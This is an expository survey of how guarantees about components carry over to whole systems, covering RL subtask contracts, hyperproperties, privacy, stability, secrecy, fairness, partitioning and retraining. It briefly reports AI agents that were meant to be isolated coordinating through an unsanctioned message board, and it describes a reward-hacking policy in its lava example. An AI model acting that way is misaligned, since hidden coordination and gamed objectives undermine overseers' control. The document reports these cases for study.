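A guarantee needs a bound that holds from the worst starting state, instead of an average over starting states. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) uses such bounds to combine policies (rules for choosing actions) learned by trial and error. Each subtask has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. Its specification sets a minimum probability of reaching an exit state within that limit from every entry state.

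If one subtask's exit states all lie within the next one's entry states, the lower bounds on their success probabilities multiply. Three subtasks in a row that each succeed with a probability of at least 0.95 all succeed with a probability of at least 0.95³, or about 0.857, whereas the union bound would give 0.85. Multiplying the bounds does not require the failures to be independent, because the robot starts the second room in a permitted state no matter how it got through the first, and the bound of 0.95 applies from every permitted state.

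Each entry state has to include every variable that affects the next policy. In one experiment, a ball rolls through a labyrinth under simulated physics. It can enter the next room only within 0.5 m of a set point and at no more than 0.5 m/s, because a policy that works for a slow ball might send a fast one into lava.

A planning program chooses the route and the specification for each room. It models each subtask as a step that either succeeds with the specified probability or fails for good, and searches for the least demanding set of specifications that meets the requirement for the whole task. Neary and colleagues prove that if every subtask meets its specification, the real probability of success is at least as high as this simplified model predicts.

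In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a labyrinth without touching lava, with a probability of at least 0.95. Each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. The direct route needed four subtasks, and the program required a success probability of about 0.97 on each of the two hardest. The policy for one of these, the upper lava room, reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. The program then chose a longer route around the lava and trained five more policies to about 0.99 each, which was enough to meet the overall requirement.

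The training took fewer than two million steps, compared with about thirty million for a single agent that learned the whole task. In the version with the rolling ball, it took 450,000 steps, while the single agent still failed after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues say the comparison is unfair because the divided system received the entry and exit conditions in advance. More distinctively, the predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones. In one case, the program correctly predicted that a new combination of trained policies would meet its requirement in an unfamiliar labyrinth, before the agent had taken a step there.

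These predictions used weaker estimates than the theorem requires. After training a policy in the grid version, Neary and colleagues ran it 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used its success rate as the estimate. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.99 from half its entry states and 0.91 from the rest, this test gives about 0.95. But if the previous policy always exits into the difficult half, the actual probability of success is 0.91.

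Sampling error also accumulates. Five policies that each fail 3 times in 300 have an estimated joint success rate of 0.951. The 95% lower bound for each policy is about 0.974, and multiplying the five bounds gives only 0.88. An earlier version of the work, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), mentions a standard inequality that would provide such bounds, but the experiments in both versions use the plain estimates. A safety guarantee would need more than these estimates, which Neary and colleagues call rough but argue are good enough for choosing what to train.

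### Contracts for teams of learning agents

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the method to agents with different abilities. In its main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze as they do in chess. They must press plates, sometimes two at once, to open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

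A diagram of the whole task lists the events that must occur and the orders in which they may occur. Klukas and Neary show how to divide it automatically into one contract per event. Each contract records whether its event may be needed later, is possible now or is no longer needed. It also sets a time limit, a minimum probability of success and a rule for choosing the next event. The contract does not name an agent, so any component that can meet it may be used.

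Klukas and Neary then prove that if two components meet their contracts, the combination meets the combined contract, as long as the contracts cover different events and the agents are allowed to do both jobs. The proof is one sentence long because the team works on one event at a time and the model assumes that idle agents do not interfere. These assumptions exclude much of what makes teamwork hard to analyse, such as two robots meeting in a corridor. The paper lists relaxing them as future work.

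During training, the program assigns events to agents, measures how well the agents do and revises the plan. In the maze, the king's success rate at pressing the yellow plate was still 1% after about 940,000 steps. The program switched to another route and later gave two of the king's new jobs to the knight. The final team completed the maze in the one demonstration run the paper reports.

On three other cooperative tasks, the method succeeded in every final test for all five training runs. In a separate timing trial, competing methods took 7 to 11 times as long. They used a different learning algorithm, however, so the trial does not show how much of the speedup came from the contracts. As in the earlier work, the success probabilities are estimates from sample runs, and Klukas and Neary state that they are not certified bounds.

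### A correct model and a correct objective

Each of these methods starts from a model that somebody supplies. LQG design needs the equations of motion and the noise levels. Zilberstein's schedules need performance profiles that match the problems the robot will meet, and vision has a different profile if it improves more slowly in fog. The labyrinth predictions assume that the agent slips as often in use as in training. If the floor is more slippery, the success rate may fall in every room at once, and the product of the old rates is no longer a lower bound.

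The methods also need an objective. A quadratic objective treats an offset of 8 m as four times as bad as one of 4 m, even if there is a wall at 5 m. Engineers often choose this form because they can solve the resulting problem, so the controller may be optimal for an objective that nobody has.

The rolling-ball experiment shows which mistakes in an objective the method can detect. To speed up learning, Neary and colleagues penalised the ball at every step according to its distance from the exit. With that reward alone, a policy could learn to roll the ball into the lava, because this ended the attempt and stopped the penalties. They added a penalty for touching lava to prevent this. Testing against the specification would have exposed such a policy even without the added penalty, because the test counts how often the ball reaches the exit, regardless of the reward used in training.

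No similar test checks the exit condition. Touching lava counts as failure in the labyrinth because the designers decided it should. A household robot whose only exit condition is reaching the kitchen in time can meet its specification while breaking vases on the way.

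## Properties that do not carry over from parts to whole

The robot that breaks the vases fails because its specification is poor. A system can also fail when every component meets a good specification, because some properties of components do not carry over to the system they form. Whether a property carries over depends largely on what kind of property it is.

### Properties of a single trace

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the rule that a program never writes to the network after reading a file as an example of a trace property, meaning one that each trace has or lacks by itself. If P is the set of traces that obey the rule, a component with trace set M obeys it when M ⊆ P. Joining M to another component N leaves only the traces in M ∩ N, which are all in P, so the rule still holds whatever N does. If N obeys a rule of its own, the joined system obeys both.

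A limit on an average over all runs can hold for a component but fail for the whole system. Suppose a server has two possible runs, one in which it responds in 0.4 seconds and one in which it takes 1.4. The mean is 0.9 seconds, which meets a limit of 1 second. If the component sending requests never sends the kind that gets the fast response, the joined system has only the slow run, and its mean of 1.4 seconds exceeds the limit. Joining the components only removed a run, but this changed the mean because the mean depends on the whole set of runs.

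Clarkson and Schneider call a property of the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A limit on each run separately would have been a trace property, and the server would have failed it from the start.

### Privacy loss adds up

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. An analysis has a privacy loss of ε if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

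Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever driven while drunk. Each person tells the truth with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who has driven drunk as from someone who has not, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that someone had driven drunk would raise it to 75% after hearing "yes". The researchers know the error rate, so they can still estimate how many people in the group have driven drunk.

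If a second survey asks the same question and each person makes a fresh random choice, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from a drunk driver as from anyone else, and the observer's probability that the person is a drunk driver rises to 90%. The factors multiply, so their logarithms, the privacy losses, add. After ten surveys the factor can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves hardly any protection.

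The same sum bounds the total loss for any two analyses of the same data that make their random choices independently, even if the second researcher sees the first result before choosing a question. The privacy guarantee therefore carries over in a weaker but known form, much as the failure probabilities in an assurance case add up under the union bound. But someone has to track the total loss across analyses. If a hospital and an insurer each publish statistics about the same patients with a loss of 1, the patients' total loss may be 2, and neither publisher can tell this from its own analysis.

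### Stability in a loop

Components that are stable separately can form an unstable system when they feed each other. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. Any component with a finite gain is stable by itself, meaning that a limited disturbance going in produces a limited one coming out. Suppose two such components, with gains of 0.8 and 1.5, are connected in a loop. A disturbance of size 1 can grow to 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 after one trip round the loop, 1.44 after two and 6.2 after ten, and continue growing.

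If the second gain is 1.1 instead, the product is 0.88 and each trip shrinks the disturbance. The echoes then add up to at most 1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + …, which is 1 / (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. By the small-gain theorem, any loop of two stable components is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Peet's lecture slides on control theory give the underlying result for linear systems. If an operation Q has a gain below 1, then I − Q has an inverse (where I leaves every signal unchanged), so engineers can solve the loop's equations for its response to any input.

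A product of the two components' gains above 1 suggests that the loop may be unstable but does not prove it, because each gain describes a worst case. If one component amplifies only slow signals and the other only fast ones, no signal gets the full amplification from both.

*Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) extends the condition to components whose gain depends on the size of the signal. For example, one component might turn a signal of size s into one of size at most s², and the other might turn it into one of size at most √s / 2. Neither has a finite gain in the ordinary sense, because the first can multiply large signals by an arbitrarily large factor and the second can do the same to very small ones. But a signal of size s that goes once around the loop returns with size at most s/4 or s/2, depending on which component it enters first,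 so every disturbance shrinks.

Certifying that each component is stable is therefore not enough, because the condition depends on both components together. Designers can still split the condition into a separate requirement for each component. If one team guarantees a gain of at most 0.8, the other team's contract can require a gain below 1.25, and each team can then work alone. The two separate calculations in Doyle's counterexample include no such condition on the loop, so an optimal filter and a controller with a wide margin can form a fragile system.

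### Secrecy under refinement

Contract refinement allows a more specific component to replace a less specific one. The replacement only removes traces, so it cannot break a trace property, but it can break secrecy. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, the specification allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 cannot deduce the secret, because a 1 is possible whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit. Each of its traces is also a trace of the first system, so it counts as a refinement, but it reveals the secret.

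Secrecy depends on what else the system could have done. An output of 1 hides the secret only if another possible trace has the same output and a different secret, and refinement may remove that trace. This can easily happen by accident. If a specification allows any bit as output, a programmer may output whatever is in memory, which may be part of a password.

Clarkson and Schneider show that a hyperproperty survives refinement exactly when removing traces can never break it. One such hyperproperty is a strict form of secrecy called observational determinism, which requires everything the public sees to depend only on public inputs. The system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret already fails this test, because its output varies while its public inputs stay the same. The test also rejects some harmless systems, such as one that lets the public see the random order in which it schedules tasks.

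A verifier can check observational determinism by running two copies of the system with the same public inputs and different secrets, and proving that their public outputs always match. "The outputs match" is an ordinary trace property of the pair, so ordinary proof methods work, although the pair has the square of the original number of states. Other properties need more copies. If a system splits a key into five shares and outputs one share per run, it takes five runs together to show that the key has leaked. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for any fixed number of copies.

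### Secrecy under composition

Two components that each keep a secret can reveal it when joined. One small example uses XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

- Component A picks a random bit k and shows it to its secret side. It then receives a bit h from the secret side and publishes h XOR k.
- Component B holds a secret bit s and publishes nothing. When it receives a bit k, it replies with k XOR s.

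A alone reveals nothing about h, because it can publish either bit for either value of h. B has no public output. But if A sends k to B and B's reply, k XOR s, becomes h, then A publishes (k XOR s) XOR k, which is s.

The leak depends on the feedback loop, because the published bit would still be random if B could send bits to A without seeing k. This fits a result about non-interference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what the public can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) raised the question of how such requirements combine, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference composes when there is no feedback.

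McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, finds that a family of secrecy properties generally survives when systems run side by side or when one feeds the next, but not when the systems form a loop. Some of these properties are strong enough to survive feedback too. One is separability, which requires that any behaviour on the secret side can occur together with any behaviour on the public side. A fails this requirement even without B, because once the secret side has received k and sent h, only one public bit is possible.

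McLean also points out that Abadi and Lamport's principle, which leads to the formula for combining contracts, does not apply to these properties, because they are not sets of traces. A tool that works only with trace contracts could therefore accept the loop of A and B. A trace in which the secret and the published bit are both 1 looks harmless by itself, and the leak appears only when someone compares it with the other traces.

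### Fair parts in an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, ask the same question about fairness. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar probabilities of a good outcome. For example, two people equally qualified for a job should be equally likely to see an advertisement for it.

Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and a job advertiser competes for it with a seller of household goods. Anna and Ben are equally qualified for the job, but Anna buys more household goods. The seller may therefore bid more often to reach Anna than Ben, which is fair by the standards of its own task. If both advertisers bid, the seller outbids the job advertiser.

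| Probability | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The seller bids | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The job advertiser bids | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The person sees the job advertisement | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

Ben is twice as likely as Anna to see the job advertisement, although the job advertiser treats them identically. Changing the rule for settling competing bids would not solve this problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any such rule and any two tasks in which people differ, some pair of individually fair classifiers gives an unfair result when combined. They also cite field studies that found this pattern in real online advertising.

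Their simplest repair is to choose one of the advertisers at random before looking at the person, and let only that advertiser decide. With a fair coin, Anna and Ben both see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. But the website then shows fewer advertisements. Anna's probability of seeing either one falls from 0.8 to 0.55, and Ben's from 0.6 to 0.35.

Classifiers for the same task can also be fair individually but unfair in combination. Suppose two students have qualifications of 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every college admits each student with a probability equal to that student's qualification. Fairness allows their chances to differ by at most 0.1, so each college is fair. If both students apply to the same two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 0.36 and 0.51, a difference of 0.15. For students with qualifications of 0.5 and 0.6, the chances are 0.75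 and 0.84, and the difference shrinks to 0.09. A second application widens small differences between students whose chance at each college is below one half and narrows them between students whose chance is above it. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that if a set of colleges is fair in combination and gives everyone at least an even chance of an offer, adding another fair college that also gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the combination fair.

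Fairness definitions that compare group averages can mislead when systems are combined. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of another group has a 100% chance and the other half has 50%, so both groups average 75%. If everyone makes two independent applications, the average chances of at least one acceptance are 93.75% and 87.5%. A test of group averages now shows a disparity, even though the differences between individuals' chances have shrunk.

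The opposite error is also possible. A job advertiser that reaches too few women might bid more for all women until the averages for men and women match. It may still miss most new mothers, because the seller of household goods outbids it for them. The advertiser may be unable to detect this, since employers often cannot lawfully collect data on who is a parent. The interaction then depends on parental status, a variable that one of the components lacks.

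### Unintended interactions and partitioning

Missing variables and pathways cause problems well beyond fairness. Rushby argues that failures of component-based systems generally come from unintended or faulty interactions. *Composition of Critical Properties* gives the example of a car's engine and transmission, which manufacturers traditionally developed separately. Integrating the two can take six months, mostly because of unforeseen consequences of their interactions and details such as the timing of messages on a shared data link. Planned signals, such as the one from the transmission to adjust the engine's ignition during a gear change, are a smaller difficulty.

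Designers sometimes overlook a whole pathway between components. In older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system had separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send the other system bad data but could not stop it from calculating. Many functions now share processors and networks. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, explains that a compositional proof about a sender and a receiver may allow for a receiver that loses or duplicates messages, but will not normally allow for one that overwrites the sender's memory or takes all of the processor's time. If that happens, the sender could produce traces outside the set M that describes it, and the argument from intersection no longer applies.

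His remedy is partitioning, which gives each component its own memory and a guaranteed share of the processor's time, as if the components still had separate computers. On a network, additional devices control when each component may transmit, so a faulty one cannot keep the others from transmitting. A property that engineers have proved for one component then stays true after they add others, even faulty ones.

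Partitioning alone satisfies some requirements. If no information may flow from one component to another, engineers leave out the channel between them. More often, some information has to flow. A secret database might have to send reports to a public one through a program that removes classified details. Partitioning can ensure that no report bypasses this program, but somebody still has to verify that the program removes the right details.

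Partitioning also cannot block a physical interaction. A jet engine's thrust reverser has doors that redirect the exhaust to slow the aircraft. The engine must not deliver more than idle thrust while the doors are unlatched, because the exhaust could blow them off, so the reverser's controller has to send the engine's controller a request for idle thrust. As Rushby points out, nobody could discover the need for that request by studying only the messages between the two controllers, so the model has to include the doors and the exhaust.

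When designers know an interaction pathway but not everything that may pass along it, they can add monitors that shut down any component that breaks a safety limit. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which systems with several layers of backup often handle much better. For the remaining interactions, Rushby recommends the kind of search that produced the four assumptions for his pair of controllers.

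A component that loses some of its function can cause others to degrade. If an autopilot gets worse speed data, it may switch to a weaker mode, which may make a third system switch too. With ten components and four modes each, there are more than a million combinations to analyse. Rushby proposes ranking the modes by severity and setting the same requirement for every component at each level. For example, a component must perform at level 2 or better if its own faults are no worse than level 2 and all its neighbours are performing at level 2 or better. Components that meet this requirement at every level cannot cause each other to fall into ever worse modes.

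### Accidents in which every part works

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, objects to treating safety as a property of components. She distinguishes accidents caused by a failed component from accidents that arise in the interactions between components. Making components more reliable reduces only the first kind. She argues that accidents involving software usually come from flawed requirements, so software can be highly reliable, meet its specification and still be unsafe.

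One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, but a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory identified a most probable cause. Unfolding the lander's legs high above the surface made a sensor signal a touchdown, and the software stored the signal. About 40 m above the ground, the software began to act on touchdown signals, found the stored one and shut down the engines. Engineers already knew that unfolding the legs could produce a false signal, so the sensor had not failed. The software followed its written requirements, which did not describe false signals.

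A defender of contracts can reply that this accident shows a missing assumption and, like the braking car's crash on the wet road, does not refute the composition theorem. The software assumed that a touchdown signal meant a touchdown. The sensors could guarantee a signal on landing, but not the absence of a signal before it. If engineers had written down both contracts, the check that the sensors' guarantee implies the software's assumption would have failed long before launch.

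The reply is correct, but the theorem is then compatible with any number of accidents, and its practical value depends on whether people find the assumption in time. In Leveson's alternative, STPA, analysts start from the accidents to avoid, work out what each component must and must not do, and then look for ways this could go wrong. She reports that analysts using it on a missile defence system found so many scenarios for an accidental launch that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component was operating as intended. This is her account of her own method, but it suggests that experienced engineers can overlook many assumptions.

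STPA has much in common with deriving contracts from a top-level requirement, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Leveson rejects certifying software as safe apart from a particular system. She also distrusts arguments meant to show that a system is safe, because people with that goal tend to notice supporting evidence. Rushby's search avoids this bias because it uses a model checker to look for failures.

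### Whether a list of assumptions can be complete

Rushby's four assumptions were provably sufficient for his model of the two controllers, but which assumptions the search can find depends on the model. One of the four concerns healthy controllers that turn different inputs into the same output. Rushby found it because his model left the controllers' calculation completely unspecified. Engineers often simplify such a model by choosing an easy calculation, such as adding 1 to the input. Different inputs then always give different outputs, so the search would have missed this failure.

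The distributor in his example may be just a solder joint between two wires, which many engineers would not consider a component. If the joint adds resistance and weakens the voltage, one controller may read a 1 where the other reads a 0.

Outside a model, no list of possible influences on a component is sure to be complete. A column in Communications of the ACM describes system specifications as "always inherently incomplete", and the solder joint is an example. Partitioning makes the problem much smaller by replacing an endless list of influences with the single claim that nothing affects a component except through its stated channels. Engineers can build and test mechanisms that enforce this claim, but it is still an assumption and can be false. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, an organisation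 that evaluates AI systems, describes how AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other coordinated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

Tests of the complete system can reveal interactions that nobody thought to list, because the real components interact through all their real pathways, though only under the conditions of the test. Mars Polar Lander's engineers tested the unfolding of the legs, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false touchdown signals did not appear. The team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

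## What learning and retraining do to guarantees about parts

Developers may retrain a learned component every week, and some components keep learning while in use. Under contract theory, the argument for the whole system still holds if the new version meets the old contract. This rule is correct but hard to apply to learned components, because much of the evidence about them is statistical and training can change what their outputs mean.

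### New inputs for an unchanged part

The proof for the braking controller covers every distance estimate the controller could receive, so the proof still holds after any change to the camera. A test result gives only the rate at which a component does its job on inputs from a certain distribution, which the other components help determine.

Suppose a camera network breaks its contract on 0.2% of pictures taken more than 40 m behind another car, and on 5% of pictures taken closer. If 5% of all pictures are close, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 5%, or 0.44%. The manufacturer then installs a controller that follows other cars more closely, so that 30% of pictures are close. The failure rate rises to 1.64%, although the camera network has not changed.

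The old figure relied on an assumption about the mix of distances, and the new controller made that assumption false. Li and colleagues call the general form of this assumption "no distribution shift", meaning that the data a system receives in use follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it. Their example is a monitor that uses conformal prediction, a method that sets a margin of error from past mistakes so that new mistakes should exceed it only at a chosen rate. If the distribution shifts, that rate is no longer guaranteed.

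Vin and colleagues write that after a change, only the changed components need new tests or proofs, which is one of the main attractions of dividing a system. This is true of proofs that cover all permitted inputs. It is true of test results only if the change leaves the other components' inputs distributed as before, and in a closed loop almost any change to the driving will alter the camera's images.

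The manufacturer can reuse some of the old evidence by recording it separately for each condition, as Watson and colleagues did for the taxiing aeroplane. In the example, the rates of 0.2% and 5% still hold under the new controller, and only the weights on them change. But if the new controller also makes the car brake harder, and hard braking tilts the camera, both rates may no longer hold.

### When a better part makes the system worse

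Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, warn that the quick gains from machine learning can bring very large maintenance costs. They sum up one cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a camera always reports distances 2 m too short, and a learned controller has adapted by adding 2 m. If another team corrects the camera without telling anyone, the controller will place every obstacle 2 m too far away and brake late. Sculley and colleagues describe this kind of fault from experience at Google but do not measure how often it occurs.

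Retraining the controller would fix that fault, but retraining does not always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a component better by its own measure but makes a later component worse, even after engineers retrain it. They found examples in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras.

The system's first network estimates disparity, how far an object shifts between the left and right pictures. A fixed formula converts disparities into points in space, and separate detectors search the points for cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the first network to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. They then retrained two kinds of detector on the output of each version. The detection scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

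| | Trained on distance | Trained on disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN detector | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet detector | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN detector | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet detector | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The second version is better at its own task, yet three of the four detection scores fell. Accurate disparities do help, since the first car detector scored 68.06 when it received perfect ones. The fall of almost seven points for pedestrians is more striking than the drops of only about one point for cars, because the published scores have no error ranges.

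The result for cars is probably due to the distance formula, which divides a constant by the disparity. With a constant of 400, a disparity of 40 means 10 m and a disparity of 10 means 40 m. Underestimating the disparity by 1 adds about 0.3 m to the shorter distance and 4.4 m to the longer one, but both mistakes add the same amount to the average disparity error. The second version had smaller errors than the first within 20 m and larger ones beyond that, and most of the cars were far away.

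The pedestrian scores need a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 m, where the second version was more accurate. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were noisier in the second version, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from training, both detectors scored higher with the second version than with the first (34.20 against 30.53, and 46.14 against 44.10).

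"Average disparity error of at most 1.3" is a poor specification because it omits what the car detector needs. A contract with a separate error limit for each range of distances would have caught the problem with cars and shown that the second version was not a safe replacement.

Some losses depend on two components together, so a contract for either one won't cover them. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 of 100 obstacles, but never the same ones, and the car brakes if either detects something. Together they miss none. A new version of the first detector misses only 5, but the second misses those 5 too, so the car now hits 5 obstacles even though the first detector has improved. Retraining whatever combines the two outputs cannot recover obstacles that neither detector reports. Wu and colleagues call this kind of loss an increase in upstream compatibility error, and Sculley and colleagues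 give the same warning about systems that average several models.

### Right decisions from wrong symbols

In these cases, the meaning of the number passed between components still matches its label, but training can break this match too. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a neural network turns a picture into symbols and fixed rules turn the symbols into a decision. The designers write the rules, but the training data usually include only the correct decisions, because labelling every symbol in every picture is expensive.

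Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network learns to output "red light" when either is present, and never outputs "pedestrian". The table shows the result in every situation, first under the ordinary rule and then in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | Network's output | Ordinary car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
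|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Go | Go |
| Red light | "Red light" | Stops, correctly | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | "Red light" | Stops, correctly | Stop | **Go** |
| Both | "Red light" | Stops, correctly | Stop | **Go** |

The ordinary car never makes a wrong decision, so testing its decisions cannot reveal the fault. More training data of the same kind cannot correct the fault either, because the network already gets every possible case right. Marconato and colleagues call this kind of fault a reasoning shortcut.

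They also show how to count the shortcuts in a task. In this example, three of the four combinations of symbols lead to "stop". A network that turns each of these three situations into any of the three combinations will always decide correctly, so there are 3³ = 27 possible networks. One of them gives the symbols their intended meanings, and the other 26 have shortcuts. If the car also has a symbol for a green light and may go only when it sees one, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of possible networks rises to 7⁷, or 823,543. Training is unlikely to produce most of these, but researchers have repeatedly found shortcuts in practice, including on driving data.

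*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a later overview by the same group, grants that shortcuts do no harm if people care only about the decisions in the original task. They do harm when people reuse the network or rely on its symbols, which are two of the main reasons for giving a system parts with meanings. The ordinary car would give a red light as its reason for stopping when it had stopped for a child. A verifier might validly prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would not show what the car does when it meets a pedestrian, because this network never outputs that symbol.

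During training, the whole system was checked against its contract, but the network was not checked against its own. A system can meet its contract even when one of its parts violates its own, so the system's success is not evidence that its parts meet their contracts.

### Fixing what the symbols mean

Extra tasks can remove shortcuts. If the network has to produce correct decisions for both the ordinary car and the ambulance, it must distinguish a red light alone from a pedestrian. This leaves 4 of the 27 possible networks, which differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is also present. Neither rule depends on that difference, but a third rule might, so the symbols are safe only for the tasks used in training.

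Better-chosen examples can also help. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits but learns only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the first sum fixes the meaning of 5, which then determines the other digits. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest training on products as an alternative. For the original two pairs, this still leaves a shortcut, because a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets every sum and product right.

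Designers can check some tasks before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an algorithm that determines whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings of its symbols. One necessary condition is that exchanging any two symbols must break some rule. "Red light or pedestrian" fails this test because exchanging the two symbols leaves the rule unchanged. Passing the test is not sufficient, and the full question is coNP-complete, so no known method answers it efficiently in every case. If the algorithm finds unintended meanings, called shortcuts, a second program adds constraints until none remain.

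The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes using just one labelled picture per digit. Nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, and the labelled pictures are meant to show which pair the network has been given. Another approach adds background knowledge about the symbols. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports that this helps only when the knowledge determines something that the decisions do not.

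These remedies have worked much better on artificial tasks than on real driving pictures. According to the August 2026 version of the overview, labelling the symbols prevented all shortcuts on three families of artificial tasks, and so did a small set of labelled examples for each symbol. None of the four remedies researchers had tried on a set of real driving pictures, including these two, prevented every shortcut.

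If some shortcuts remain, the system can at least report which symbols are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks and rewards them for finding different shortcuts. One may classify both red lights and pedestrians as red lights, and another may classify both as pedestrians, but all agree on green lights. Their disagreement shows which symbols not to trust, and measuring it requires no labels.

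The system must then propagate this uncertainty correctly. Suppose a pedestrian is in view, and the networks' average gives a probability of 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". The car should stop in both cases. But many systems store a separate probability for each symbol and treat the two as independent. Such a system calculates the probability that neither is present as 0.5 × 0.5, which gives a 25% chance that the car may go.

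### A wrong module in a joint estimate

Probabilistic modules can make each other's results worse even when they are trained separately. Suppose a stationary car measures the gap to a parked lorry with 100 radar readings and 1,000 camera readings. Each reading has a random error with variance 1 m². Since its last retraining, the camera has also overestimated distances by 1 m on average, and the probabilistic model does not include this bias.

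With a flat prior, which favours no distance over any other, the best estimate under the model is the average of all 1,100 readings. This estimate is too long by 1,000/1,100, or 0.91 m. The model's stated standard error is 1/√1,100, or 0.03 m, so the estimate is about 30 standard errors from the truth. The radar readings alone would have given a correct estimate on average, with a standard error of 0.1 m. More camera data makes the result worse. With 10,000 camera readings, the error rises to 0.99 m while the stated standard error falls to 0.01 m.

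The calculation contains no mistake. In the semantics of probabilistic programs, the weights from the two modules multiply, so each module's data, whether good or bad, affects every quantity they share. The radar module's software is unchanged and meets its specification, but the system's estimate of the gap is no longer reliable.

"Cut" inference blocks the path back. Let φ be the gap, θ something that only the camera can measure, such as the lorry's width, Y the radar readings and Z the camera readings. Ordinary inference and cut inference use different distributions for φ:

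- ordinary: p(φ | Y, Z) × p(θ | φ, Z)
- cut: p(φ | Y) × p(θ | φ, Z)

The cut version estimates the gap from the radar alone, then uses the camera readings to estimate the width for each plausible gap. Uncertainty about the gap still carries into the width estimate, but the camera readings can no longer change the gap estimate. The width may be wrong, but the distance the brakes depend on is protected from camera errors, roughly as partitioning a computer's memory protects one program's data from another program's errors.

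But the cut discards evidence. If the camera had no bias, the standard error would be 0.03 m with ordinary inference and 0.1 m with the cut. The two methods have the same average squared error when the bias is about 0.1 m, and the cut is better only above that. The cut can also take much more computation, because the program must normalise the second distribution separately for each plausible gap. Its result is not the posterior of any single model of all the data, so the usual justification for Bayesian inference does not apply to it.

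The engineers also have to know which module to trust. If they had cut out the radar's influence instead, the estimate would have been wrong by the full 1 m. In this example they could notice a problem by comparing the two averages, which differ by about 1 m when chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.1 m. They could then add the bias to the model as another unknown. With a flat prior on the bias, this gives the same estimate of the gap as the original cut, and also estimates the bias at about 1 m. This repair is better, but it works only for faults that somebody has thought to include.

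### Parts that keep learning in use

If a component changes after its approval, engineers can freeze it, check each new version or monitor its behaviour.

| Response | What it preserves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the component | The function it computes, and every proof about that function | Changes in its inputs and in the world |
| Re-verify only what changed | The system's guarantee, if the new version meets the old contract and the remaining evidence covers all permitted inputs | Test results for other components whose inputs have shifted |
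| Monitor it in use | Any property the monitor can enforce, however the component changes | Performance, and properties the monitor cannot check |

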